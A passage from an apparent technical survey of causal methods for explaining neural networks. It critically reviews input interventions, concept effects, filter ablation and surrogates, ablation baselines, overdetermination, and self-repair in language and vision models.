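The test supports a narrower conclusion. Replacing even the first number changed only about 0.2% of predictions, because the other two were still enough to identify the class. We would also see a zero under these conditions if the network used the third number as a backup, just as removing the mane from a striped animal leaves the two-feature score unchanged. Replacing the first two numbers and keeping the third would have been a better test. The comparison also casts some doubt on the causal method, which rated the second number above the first (0.72 against 0.48). The published maps showed only positive contributions,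 so the zero for the third number could hide a negative one.

The flight experiment used NASA recordings and a recurrent network that predicts an aircraft's trajectory. On one flight, the runway was slippery, the pilot could not brake in time, and the aircraft accelerated sharply after touchdown. For the predicted sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown, the causal method gave strong effects for acceleration, pitch and roll up to seven seconds earlier. A normal flight showed no such pattern, and the maps from Integrated Gradients differed less clearly between the two flights. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say their result agrees with the flight data recorder's report. But the report explains what happened to the aircraft, and a network can predict an accident well for other reasons. The comparison also covers only one flight of each kind.

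The MNIST experiment used a network that draws digits instead of classifying them. This network, the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), turns a short list of variables into a picture. Ten variables selected the digit, and ten more were free to capture other variation. As expected, setting the variable for a digit had a positive effect on the pixels where that digit appears. For the digit 8, one free variable controlled rotation, another controlled scale, and the other eight had no visible effect. This experiment is the best check of the definition because the researchers knew in advance what the digit variables did. It does not test the Taylor approximation, because they averaged over samples directly.

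### Do inputs cause one another?

The ACE is calculated by changing one input and leaving the others as they were. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that this is correct if no input causes another. In their Proposition 2, every route between two inputs passes through either a shared outside cause or the output. Intervening on an input cuts it off from the shared cause, and the route through the output carries no influence between the inputs. It follows that the intervention does not change the distribution of the other inputs (Corollary 2.1).

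This assumption allows inputs to be correlated. For example, stripes and manes go together in the training data because both depend on the kind of animal. The assumption rules out cases where one input influences another, as the income of the bank's loan applicants can influence their expenses.

Janzing and colleagues defend the same averaging on more general grounds. Because they separate an object's true features from the algorithm's inputs, the assumption is automatically true of an ordinary network, whose input cells do not influence one another. For any set T of inputs that the experimenter fixes, they derive

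E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

where X_rest, the remaining inputs, keeps its usual joint distribution. Those inputs stay correlated with each other and lose only their connection to the inputs in T.

Janzing and colleagues criticised the theory behind SHAP, a popular explanation package. SHAP uses Shapley values, which credit each feature with its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features. This requires a rule for handling the features not yet added. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, proposed averaging over the values those features take in cases that resemble the present one. Because this conditional average is hard to compute, they used the unconditional average as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the unconditional average is the right one to use, and that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional average made SHAP worse.

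In their example of a function that ignores x2, the conditional rule gives x2 a Shapley value of +0.25 when both features are present and −0.25 when both are absent. The unconditional rule gives it zero. It would be hard to defend an explanation that credits an input the function never uses.

Their numerical experiments add less. They used linear functions, for which the right attribution is the feature's weight times its distance from its mean, and found that the unconditional rule came closer to this value on simulated data and on smartphone motion readings. But for a linear function, the unconditional Shapley value equals this value apart from sampling error, so the result was almost guaranteed.

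### Pictures that never occur

The drawback of the unconditional average is that it includes inputs unlike any in the data. In the two-feature example, forcing stripes to 1 gives half the animals stripes and no mane, and forcing stripes to 0 gives half of them a mane and no stripes. The baseline is worse, since it covers values of a between 0 and 1, which never occur.

Training did not ensure that the classifier would handle such inputs sensibly. A critic can reasonably object that an average over them describes the classifier's behaviour on inputs it will never receive.

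Even if this objection holds, the ACE can still be right about the network, but the average may not be worth knowing. It is useful to an auditor who expects edited photographs or unusual animals, and less so to someone who wants to understand ordinary use. That person cannot simply restrict the average to realistic inputs, though, because no realistic input in this data separates stripes from manes.

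Compromise is easier with real photographs, because the features of interest are seldom perfectly correlated. Some researchers try to keep the altered inputs realistic by letting a change to one input spread to others, and some by changing a whole property of the picture instead of a pixel.

### Effects that travel through other inputs

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, build the causal links among inputs into the network itself. Their example is a model that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. In the real world, status influences education and job role. They suggest that a fair model should give status no direct effect on predicted income, though status may still affect it through education and job role. An ordinary network has no connection from status to education, so any ACE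 for status reflects only its direct effect.

They separate the effects with three comparisons. Let x* be the reference value of an input and x its new value:

- The total effect compares the output under do(x) with the output under do(x*), letting the inputs that x influences respond.
- The direct effect changes x* to x but holds those inputs at the values they would have under x*.
- The indirect effect leaves the input itself at x* and gives those inputs the values they would have under x.

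Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. This holds for linear functions but not in general. If stripes caused manes in the two-feature classifier, the direct, indirect and total effects of adding stripes would each be 1, because either feature alone is enough.

The researchers add connections between the input neurons, following a causal graph they supply, so that one input can affect the output indirectly through another. Each round of training has two phases. In the first, they train the ordinary layers. In the second, the network computes the dependent inputs from their causes, and the researchers train the whole network together, penalising differences between the computed inputs and the real ones.

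They then compared estimated total effects with effects calculated from the data. On measurements of proteins in cells, the typical error was 0.22 for their method, 0.71 for the ACE and 1.05 for Integrated Gradients. On lung-cancer data, it was 0.54 for their method, 0.78 for the ACE and 0.56 for a version of Shapley values that uses the causal graph. The difference of 0.02 between their method and the Shapley version is much smaller than the spread of 0.33 in their own result. They had no established graph for a data set on cars, so they drew one from domain knowledge and asked the language model GPT-3.5 to check its arrows.

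These comparisons score a method by how well it matches causal effects in the world. The original ACE describes a network that is already trained, so it would score badly if it faithfully described a network that had learned the wrong effects. The new method requires training a different network, so it cannot explain a classifier already in use. It also assumes that the inputs have no hidden common causes, so it does not apply to the stripes and manes.

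### Changing a property of the picture

A pixel is an odd thing to intervene on, since nobody asks whether a photograph is a zebra because of its 700th number. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, move the intervention back to the process that produces the picture. They treat properties such as "contains a car" as causes of the pixels and define the effect of a property C on a classifier f as

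CaCE(C, f) = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

In the motivating example, cars and bicycles often appear together in the training pictures, but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. A method based on correlation would identify cars as a reason for the label "bicycle". Editing the cars out would barely change the bicycle score, so the CaCE would be close to zero.

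The difficulty is producing the edited pictures. Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional VAE, which generates pictures to match a given label and property. They used it either to generate pairs of new pictures that differ only in the property, or to encode a real picture and regenerate it with the property reversed. They tested both methods on data where they could make the correct edit themselves. One set showed horizontal or vertical bars in red or green, and the classifier's task was to identify the direction. Another showed bathrooms and showers, some with an object pasted in.

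| Share with the property in each class | True effect | Estimate from new pairs | Estimate from redrawn pictures | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bars: 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red bars: 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Red bars: 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Pasted object: 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Pasted object: 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

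The observed difference, which compares pictures with and without the property, was too high every time. The new pairs came much closer to the true effect. Redrawing real pictures missed most of the effect in the third row, so using a generative model does not guarantee a good estimate.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the VAE learns from the same pictures and may draw a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. They propose checking that the class label itself has a large effect and that a random dummy property has almost none. Their model for coloured digits passed both checks, with an effect of 0.152 for the label, out of a maximum of 0.2, and 0.003 for the dummy property. Failing either check would suggest a problem, but passing both does not establish that the estimate is correct. For photographs of celebrities they could not make perfect edits, so they compared their estimates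 for blonde hair with those from another picture generator. Close agreement could also mean that the two generators made similar mistakes.

CaCE avoids one kind of unrealistic input, because it changes all the pixels of an object together. It still allows the kind in the two-feature data, where setting the stripes property leaves the manes unchanged, and the CaCE of stripes is still 0.5. Goyal and colleagues assume that one can change a property without changing any others, and they note that this can fail when properties are mutually exclusive.

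Modern image editors can change a property gradually. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, give an editor an instruction such as darkening an animal's fur, increase the strength of the edit step by step, and record the classifier's output each time. Their score is the average absolute change in output per step. Comparing only the first and last pictures could miss an effect. For instance, if someone's brown hair turns grey and then platinum white, an age classifier might predict an older age and then a younger one again.

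They tested this on three classifiers of cats and dogs. One was trained on ordinary pictures, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. On a picture of a dog, darkening the fur changed the answer of both biased classifiers but not that of the ordinary one. Fur colour scored 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the ordinary one, while changes to the background scored below 0.001 for all three. The plotted curves and the changed answers distinguished the classifiers, but the score alone would have suggested that all three relied on fur colour about equally.

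Penzel and Denzler also pasted coloured patches into photographs of melanomas, because such patches often appear beside harmless moles in a public collection. A network trained on pictures with this bias scored 0.00531 for the patches, compared with 0.00061 for a network of the same design trained without them, and on average the biased network switched from "melanoma" to "healthy" as the patch appeared. The researchers controlled this edit exactly, but an automatic editor may change more than instructed, so a person has to check the pictures. Someone also has to think of the property before the method can test it.

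### Causes of one prediction

Strobel and colleagues try to list the reasons for a decision, which neither an average effect nor a curve for one picture does. They look for minimal sets of facts and call each set an actual cause, following a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. For an animal with stripes and a mane, the only actual cause of the full zebra score is the two features together, because removing one leaves the other.

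The answer changes if one feature causes the other. If removing the stripes also removed the mane, the stripes alone would be a cause, and the pair would no longer count because it would not be minimal. Treating the inputs as independent would then give too large a set. Strobel and colleagues found mostly this error on artificial problems. Of 15,776 causes found under the independence assumption, 74.3% still changed the outcome but were not minimal, 20.7% were correct, and 5.0% were what they call spurious. Assuming independence recovered only a third of the true minimal causes.

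Their study of the US food assistance programme used a network that flags households whose benefits may be wrong. The network had 20 yes-or-no inputs, and the programme's rules determine ten of them from the other ten. For the 11 distinct household profiles the network flagged in the test data, the median number of causes was 23 with the rules and 50 without them. Of the 1,118 causes found without the rules, 167 (14.9%) were spurious and another 166 matched a cause found with the rules.

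Strobel and colleagues made each proposed change, let the dependent inputs update according to the rules, and counted the cause as "spurious" if the household remained flagged. Their definition of a cause is more permissive than this test, because it allows an experimenter to hold other features at their real values. Holding all of them there gives the same calculation as treating the inputs as independent, so every "spurious" set still contains at least one actual cause by their own definition. The 14.9% is better read as the share of proposed changes that would fail to clear a household once the rules took effect. That is a serious fault in advice about what would have to change, but it does not mean that the network ignored those inputs.

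## The causal effect of a filter or unit inside the network

These methods all alter the input image, so they cannot identify the filter an engineer would need to repair. Finding it requires an intervention inside the network. Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, made an early attempt to rank filters by their effect. They worked mostly on a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network.

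### One number per filter

The surrogate's graph comes from the architecture. It has a node for every filter, with an arrow from each filter in one layer to each filter in the next.

The surrogate needs a single number for each filter's activation map, M. Narendra and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

‖M‖ = √(Σ m²)

The method runs the pictures through the network and records the norm of every filter's response map. A map with a 3, a 4 and zeros elsewhere, for example, has a norm of 5. To include interventions in the data, the method also sets a random 10% of the filters in a layer to zero and records the norms in later layers.

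Next, they fit a regression for each filter to predict its norm from the norms of all the filters in the previous layer. A table of probabilities would be far too large, because even with one bit per filter, a filter with 256 parents would need 2²⁵⁶ rows, or about 10⁷⁷.

The method ranks a filter by setting its norm to zero in the surrogate, recomputing everything downstream and measuring how far the accuracy falls. A norm is zero only when every entry in the map is zero, so this represents switching the filter off. In the first layer of VGG19, a convolutional network, filters 15, 11 and 20 were the most important and filters 8, 55 and 10 the least.

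### How closely the surrogate follows the network

Narendra and colleagues tested the method on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The last column below gives the smallest possible share of pictures that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, given their accuracies.

| Network | Network's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Minimum disagreement |
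|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.910 | 0.902 | 0.8% |
| ResNet32 | 0.924 | 0.727 | 19.7% |
| LeNet5 | 0.706 | 0.830 | 12.4% |

They call these accuracies reasonable and satisfactory, but the LeNet5 result is a problem for anyone who wants to use the surrogate to explain the network. A faithful copy would repeat the network's mistakes and also score 0.706. This surrogate correctly classifies pictures that the network gets wrong, and these make up at least 12.4% of all the pictures, so it must be computing something different.

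Even for VGG19, the surrogate and the network could disagree on up to 18.8% of the pictures, since the network is wrong on 9% and the surrogate on 9.8%, and these may be different pictures. Narendra and colleagues do not report how often the two give the same answer, a figure that would be more useful than their error rates.

The accuracies are also puzzling because all the regressions on norms are linear. The VGG19 surrogate should therefore reduce to one weighted sum of the 64 first-layer norms for each category, and those norms do not record where in the picture a filter responded. Such a simple classifier seems very unlikely to reach 90% on CIFAR-10. Perhaps the later equations received norms from the real network instead of predictions from the earlier equations. If so, the check does not test whether a change to an early filter travels correctly through the surrogate, which the ranking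 depends on.

Narendra and colleagues also tried a binary version, in which a filter counts as 1 if its norm is below a threshold (the mean plus a measure of spread) and as 0 otherwise. Random forests, a standard prediction method, predicted this bit correctly 98.7% of the time on average, but the assembled surrogate classified pictures less accurately than random guessing. They attribute this to the information lost in reducing a map to one bit.

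The high average accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because always answering 1 would be right 84% of the time if the norms were normally distributed and the threshold were one standard deviation above the mean. In a layer of 512 filters, an accuracy of 98.7% still means about seven wrong bits per picture. The next layer's predictions build on those errors, so good predictions for single filters do not guarantee a good model of the network.

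### When a surrogate is worth having

Narendra and colleagues wanted a surrogate to avoid the computation needed for retraining, which they, like Moraffah and colleagues, counted as part of ablation. Retraining can also hide what a component did. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), ResNets that lost the neurons with the largest 10% of weights stayed near chance on CIFAR-10 even after retraining. When ResNets lost neurons from any other weight range, retraining restored their accuracy and sometimes improved it. Those neurons may still have mattered to the original network's decisions.

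Without retraining, ranking the filters of VGG19 takes one extra pass through the test pictures for each of its 5,504 convolutional filters. This is feasible, since *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) reports that one pass of 50,000 photographs through a modern classifier took about two minutes on older graphics hardware. Narendra and colleagues had already set filters to zero in the real network to get data for their regressions. They could have measured the loss of accuracy there, but they do not report checking their ranking against it.

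A linear surrogate can also get the answer wrong in a predictable way. Suppose someone fits one to the two-feature classifier, using all four combinations of h1 and h2 equally often. The best fit is

y ≈ 0.25 + 0.5 · h1 + 0.5 · h2

For an animal with both stripes and a mane, the linear equation predicts that removing h1 lowers the score by 0.5. In the real classifier the score does not change, because h2 alone is enough. A linear equation cannot represent the rule that either h1 or h2 is enough.

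Surrogates make more sense when there are too many experiments to run. VGG19 has about 15 million pairs of filters, and a fast surrogate could suggest which pairs to test. The experimenter would then need to confirm its predictions on the network, using interventions that were not used to fit the surrogate.

### What to put in a unit's place

An experimenter who ablates a unit in the real network has to choose its new value. McGrath and colleagues list four options: zero, the unit's mean activation, its activation on a noisy version of the same input, and its activation on another input drawn at random. The last, called resample ablation, requires averaging the results over many draws.

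The choice can change the answer completely. For example, an animal with full stripes and half a mane has h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.5, and the two-feature classifier gives it a score of 1. In the training data, h1 is 0 in half the examples and 1 in the other half.

| Replacement for h1 | New value of h1 | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Resampled | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.75 on average | 0.25 |

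Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling all give correct drops in the score, but for different changes to the unit. Zero ablation sets its output to zero. Mean ablation replaces its output with its average over all pictures, and resampling replaces it with its response to some other picture. Mean ablation averages the activations before running the network, while resampling averages the scores afterwards, so the two differ whenever the later layers are non-linear.

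Setting a filter's output to zero is the right test for an engineer who plans to delete the filter. It is a worse way to measure how much the filter's information matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the network. McGrath and colleagues consider resampling the most principled option, since every replacement is an activation the network produces. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) instead look for the constant that damages performance least, which makes any remaining damage harder to attribute to a badly chosen value.

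Kousar and Zia compared mean and resample ablation on the 12 main processing blocks of an image classifier. Both methods ranked the blocks in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.96), but resampling did significantly more damage for seven of them. They had expected the greater damage because two random activations are typically about 1.4 times as far apart as one activation is from the mean.

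### Later methods that use the real network

Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, cut connections in the trained network itself. They start from one category, such as "zebra", and work backwards:

1. For each node in the last hidden layer, set the weights of its connection to the zebra score to zero and record the change in the score over many zebra pictures.
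2. Use a t-test at the 5% level to decide whether the average change differs from zero. If cutting the connection lowers the score, the node is "critical". If cutting it raises the score, the node is "harmful".
3. Move down one layer, cut each node's connections to the critical nodes found above, and repeat.

The tests used four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Masking less than 20% of the critical neurons for a category drastically reduced accuracy on that category. Even masking half of them removed at most 3.8% of a network's neurons on average. This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter, though the plotted results include no comparison with masking the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

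The researchers also repeated the search 1,000 times, weakening the connections by different amounts instead of cutting them, and 98% to 100% of the nodes appeared every time. They conclude that the graphs are trustworthy, but this stability only shows that weakening and cutting lead to the same selection. With enough pictures, a t-test can also detect a tiny effect, so a statistically significant effect is not necessarily large.

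*Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024) introduces TRACER, which also runs the real network but intervenes only on its input. TRACER replaces parts of the picture with a baseline value, records the activations of every layer, and merges neighbouring layers whose activations are very similar. For one handwritten digit, merging reduced eight recorded outputs of AlexNet to four groups, which Diallo and colleagues call causal nodes.

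Changing the input shows how a change in the picture affects each layer, but not what the layer contributes to the answer, because no one sets the layer's activations directly. Two layers may also have similar activations without being interchangeable. Diallo and colleagues used the groups to design a smaller network, which cut the number of parameters from 11.7 million to 0.06 million and lowered accuracy only from 99.64% to 99.48%. This reduction is useful, but AlexNet was built for 1,000 categories of photographs and is far larger than classifying ten handwritten digits requires.

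### When either of two units is enough

The method of Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues would find nothing in the two-feature classifier. Every zebra in its training data has both stripes and a mane, and ablating the hidden units then gives these scores:

| Intervention at (1, 1) | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| do(h1 = 0) | 1 |
| do(h2 = 0) | 1 |
| do(h1 = 0, h2 = 0) | 0 |

Neither unit has an effect on its own, so testing one unit at a time would suggest that no hidden unit matters, although the two together account for the whole score. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it would still have broken if one of them had not been thrown, but it would be strange to conclude that neither rock broke it.

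Mueller argues that such cases systematically bias searches, because networks may encode some kinds of features more redundantly than others. But he notes that components usually add to one another's effects, which makes each one detectable, and that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model.

One remedy is to add activity as well as remove it. Switching h1 on in a picture with neither feature reveals its effect. But this test fails if the classifier needs both features, because adding one alone doesn't raise the score, even though removing either one from a picture with both eliminates it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that removing signals cannot recover all the parts of an "or", and restoring them cannot recover all the parts of an "and". An experimenter who doesn't know which kind of combination the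 network uses needs both tests.

Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, build both tests into a method for convolutional networks. For a set of filters F, with p the probability of the category, they define

necessity = (p − p without F) / p

sufficiency = p with only F / p

If we treat the score as a probability, h1 has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1 at (1, 1), while h1 and h2 together have a necessity of 1. Xuan and colleagues use Shapley values to divide a group's necessity among its members, which would give each unit 0.5. However, they first discard filters with low individual necessity to save computation. In a larger network, this could remove h1 and h2 before they are tested together, and their importance would show only in the sufficiency score.

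### Self-repair in language models

In the two-feature classifier, removing h1 does not change h2's activation. Language models are more complicated because removing one layer may change the output of later ones.

McGrath and colleagues measured this with 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Their model alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and MLP layers, which process each word position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total, and the model computes the score of each possible next word from that total. The researchers could therefore calculate how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the highest-scoring word. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then recalculated the contributions of all the later layers.

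Ablating a layer often lowered the leading word's score by much less than the layer's own contribution, because later layers changed in response. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, a later attention layer contributed substantially more. They call this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally push the leading word's score down, also pushed it down less after the ablation.

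Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, so a layer that contributed 10 points would appear to contribute only about 3. The size of the missing contribution predicted the compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. The model showed this effect although its developers had not used dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout had earlier been suggested as the cause of such backups.

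The word "repair" suggests that the network detects the damage and responds to it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of the compensation to a small share of neurons in the last MLP layer and suspected that other mechanisms were involved. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler account. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried about half the effect on the answer. They gradually varied the signal in those neurons from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to its opposite (λ = −1), and measured the contribution E of components downstream.

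A backup that switches on in an emergency should do nothing until the signal becomes weak. Instead, the contributions followed straight lines:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ that reliably differed from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the signal even in the undamaged model. When the signal weakens, this opposition weakens too, which looks like repair. The fitted lines also predicted responses at intermediate strengths left out of the fit, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

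This account fits the causal reading of a network well. An ablation doesn't change the functions that the other components compute, so any compensation must already be part of how those components respond to their inputs. The evidence that the response is linear is narrower, coming mainly from one true-or-false task and from components chosen because their outputs favour or suppress words for truth and falsity.

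Removing the main components makes their backups easier to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ranks each remaining component by how much its ablation effect grows after that removal. Other researchers had already identified backup components in GPT-2 small, an early language model. On that model, the method scored 0.941 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The best method that left the main components in place scored 0.665.

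### Redundancy in vision models

Kousar and Zia ran the clearest recent vision experiment. They studied MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the patches of a picture in sequence. Using all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, they ablated the blocks of its smallest version, singly and in groups, by replacing their activations with mean activations.

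| Blocks removed | Sum of the six single losses | Loss when removed together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba blocks | 1.1 points | 3.9 points | 3.7 |
| Six attention blocks | 3.0 points | 20.6 points | 7.0 |

In the largest version, the ratio for attention blocks reached 8.4, so testing one block at a time would badly underestimate their combined effect.

Kousar and Zia also tested whether the damage came from losing a block's information or from disturbing the network at that point. They added a disturbance of the same size in the same place, but shuffled it among the channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. Ablating the most damaging single block caused a drop of 1.13 points, while adding the shuffled disturbance caused a drop of 1.29 points. The block's high rank therefore reflects its sensitive location more than its content. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer,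 real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled disturbances, so the test can detect when a block's content matters.

For whole groups in the smallest MambaVision, shuffled disturbances multiplied the damage by only 1.6 and 2.5, even when the researchers kept the disturbances aligned across blocks. The extra damage from real ablation is good evidence that the blocks in a group carry overlapping information. Kousar and Zia call this compensation, but unlike McGrath and colleagues, they did not measure whether the surviving blocks changed their contributions after a single ablation. Redundancy alone can produce the same pattern. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes constructed cases in which no single ablation changes the decision, although nothing in the system repairs itself.

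Convolutional networks show redundancy too. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), a classifier still gave pictures of Birman cats a probability of 0.83 after the experimenters removed 70% of the channels in random order. When they started with the channels most closely tied to the cat's tail, the probability was 0.61.

*Beyond Head Importance* (2026) addresses self-repair more directly. It measures the effect of ablating parts of attention layers in video transformers before and after the next MLP layer, and finds that some parts' rankings change substantially between the two measurements. Later processing can therefore alter the effect of an ablation. But the recovery it reports came after further training, so it is not the immediate compensation seen in language models. There is good evidence for redundancy in vision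 models, but still little for self-repair.

### Reading a null result

Suppose setting channel 42 to zero leaves a photograph's zebra score unchanged. The total effect of this change is then zero for that photograph, as long as the rest of the network stays available. An engineer who wants to delete only channel 42 can correctly conclude that doing so won't change this photograph's zebra score.

A channel may contribute to the score even if removing it leaves the score unchanged, because the channel may have a backup or a later layer may compensate. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) tests for backups in image networks by predicting a channel's activation from eight others in the same layer and substituting the prediction. If the network works equally well with the substitute, the channel may carry relevant information that the other eight also carry.

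An average effect near zero is weak evidence that a unit is unimportant, because the unit may matter a great deal for a few pictures. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) measures the effect that each neuron in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, has through later attention layers. Each neuron's indirect effect was significant for fewer than 2% of the pictures.

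The result also depends on what the experimenter measures. Accuracy changes only when a different category gets the highest score, so a score can fall a long way without affecting accuracy. The two can even move in opposite directions. When Kousar and Zia ablated one of MambaVision's last attention blocks, accuracy fell while the average probability of the correct category rose.

Units that have little effect when ablated one at a time can have a large effect when ablated together. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), a study of transformers, ablating the components in one group individually reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1%, while ablating them together reduced it by 43.8%.

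## Concepts as causal variables, and why several explanations can fit

In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) accept that a causal model built from individual neurons is technically correct, but object that it may not give people the explanation they want. Ablations might show, for example, that channels 42 and 17 can each make up for the loss of the other, which may mean nothing to someone who asked why the network labelled an image "zebra". A person may also want to know how much detecting a head contributes to detecting a pedestrian, and cannot find out if they can change only individual neurons.

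Harradon and colleagues propose building the causal model from concept variables instead. A concept variable combines many activations into something that, ideally, a person can name. The model should relate inputs to outputs as the network does, and respond the same way when someone changes the input. CaCE also uses concepts that people can name, but it starts from a property someone has chosen and edits the pictures, whereas Harradon and colleagues start from the activations and look for names afterwards.

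### Compressing activations into concepts

Their method uses autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a code and then reconstruct the input from the code. The researchers insert several at even intervals among the convolutional layers of a trained classifier. Each autoencoder turns a layer's activations a into a code c(a), a stack of maps, and decodes it into approximate activations d(c(a)). The rest of the classifier, r, then runs on the approximation.

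Training penalises two reconstruction errors:

shallow loss = |d(c(a)) − a|

deep loss = KL(r(a) ‖ r(d(c(a))))

The shallow loss adds up the differences between the original and the reconstructed activations. The deep loss compares the classifier's output probabilities with and without the autoencoder, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The deep loss has much more weight, so the autoencoder can alter the activations somewhat as long as the classification stays the same.

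A further penalty favours codes that are easy to interpret, with few active maps, little overlap between maps and smooth patches within each map. Harradon and colleagues chose the penalty weights by looking at the results and adjusting the weights by factors of ten until the output "seemed reasonable", so their judgement helped determine the concepts.

To measure causal effects, they set each coded map to zero at random with probability 0.1 and record how later layers change. They prefer this to overwriting activations directly, which can create combinations that no picture would produce. They expect the decoder to restore the usual correlations between activations. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because the decoder learned from the codes of real pictures, not from codes with maps removed.

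The method then averages each map into one number and sorts that number into one of two bins. It then fits a Bayesian network, a causal graph in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. Such tables were impractical for Narendra and colleagues, whose filters could have 256 direct causes. They are practical here because the code is sparse enough. The results for one pedestrian detector list only 14 variables, with at most four from any one autoencoder.

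The Bayesian network is again a surrogate, and Harradon and colleagues do not report how often it agrees with the classifier. They use it to calculate the effect of setting a variable X to x on an output y:

effect = P(y | do(X = x), Z) − P(y | Z)

Z is everything already known, except for variables downstream of X. The expected causal effect averages this effect over the values of X, weighting each value by its probability given all the evidence. It therefore compares fixing X at a plausible value with leaving X alone, which is different from the drop in score from removing X.

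### Who named the concepts

The pedestrian results come from VGG16, a convolutional network, trained on the Inria collection of street photographs. These are four of the 14 variables:

| Variable | Expected causal effect | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4, map 6 | 0.175 | none |
| Level 3, map 3 | 0.097 | a person's outline |
| Level 2, map 10 | 0.057 | none |
| Level 3, map 28 | 0.0007 | feet |

To name a map, Harradon and colleagues displayed the pictures whose versions of that map were most similar and judged for themselves what the pictures had in common. They used the same method to find maps for heads and body colour in a bird classifier. The paper doesn't name the variable with the largest effect on pedestrian detection, so readers can't tell what the most influential part of the model represents.

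They suggest that the tiny effect of the "feet" map means visible feet may matter little to the classifier. This conclusion holds only if the map responds to feet and no other map carries the same information. Looking at similar pictures cannot establish either condition. Feet also tend to appear with legs and a body, so overdetermination could explain the small effect. Painting out the feet in a set of photographs would be a more direct test.

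### Different variables for the same network

Harradon and colleagues also explain why the variables need not be the network's own activations. Suppose someone inserts two linear layers into a network, and the second exactly undoes the first. The output stays the same for every picture, but the activations between the two layers are mixtures of the old ones, and whoever inserted the layers can choose the mixtures.

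The two-feature classifier shows how much the choice can matter. Its hidden units are h1 (stripes) and h2 (mane). Define two new variables:

s = h1 + h2

d = h1 − h2

Nothing is lost, because h1 = (s + d)/2 and h2 = (s − d)/2. The formula for the score becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − s)

The variable d has dropped out, so changing it while holding s fixed never affects the score. For an animal with both stripes and a mane, s is 2 and d is 0. Setting one variable to zero then has these results:

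| Intervention | Score |
|---|---|
| do(h1 = 0) | 1 |
| do(h2 = 0) | 1 |
| do(s = 0) | 0 |
| do(d = 0) | 1 |

The score is overdetermined when described in terms of h1 and h2, so neither unit makes a difference on its own. Describing it in terms of s and d removes the overdetermination, because s alone accounts for the score. Both descriptions are correct, and we can translate one into the other. For example, setting s to zero for this animal means setting both h1 and h2 to zero.

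The simpler causal explanation uses a variable that is harder to name, because people have no word for "stripes plus mane". Some interventions on the new variables also require activations that the network cannot produce. For an animal with stripes and no mane, s and d are both 1, and setting s to zero while keeping d at 1 would require h2 to be −0.5, which a ReLU cannot output.

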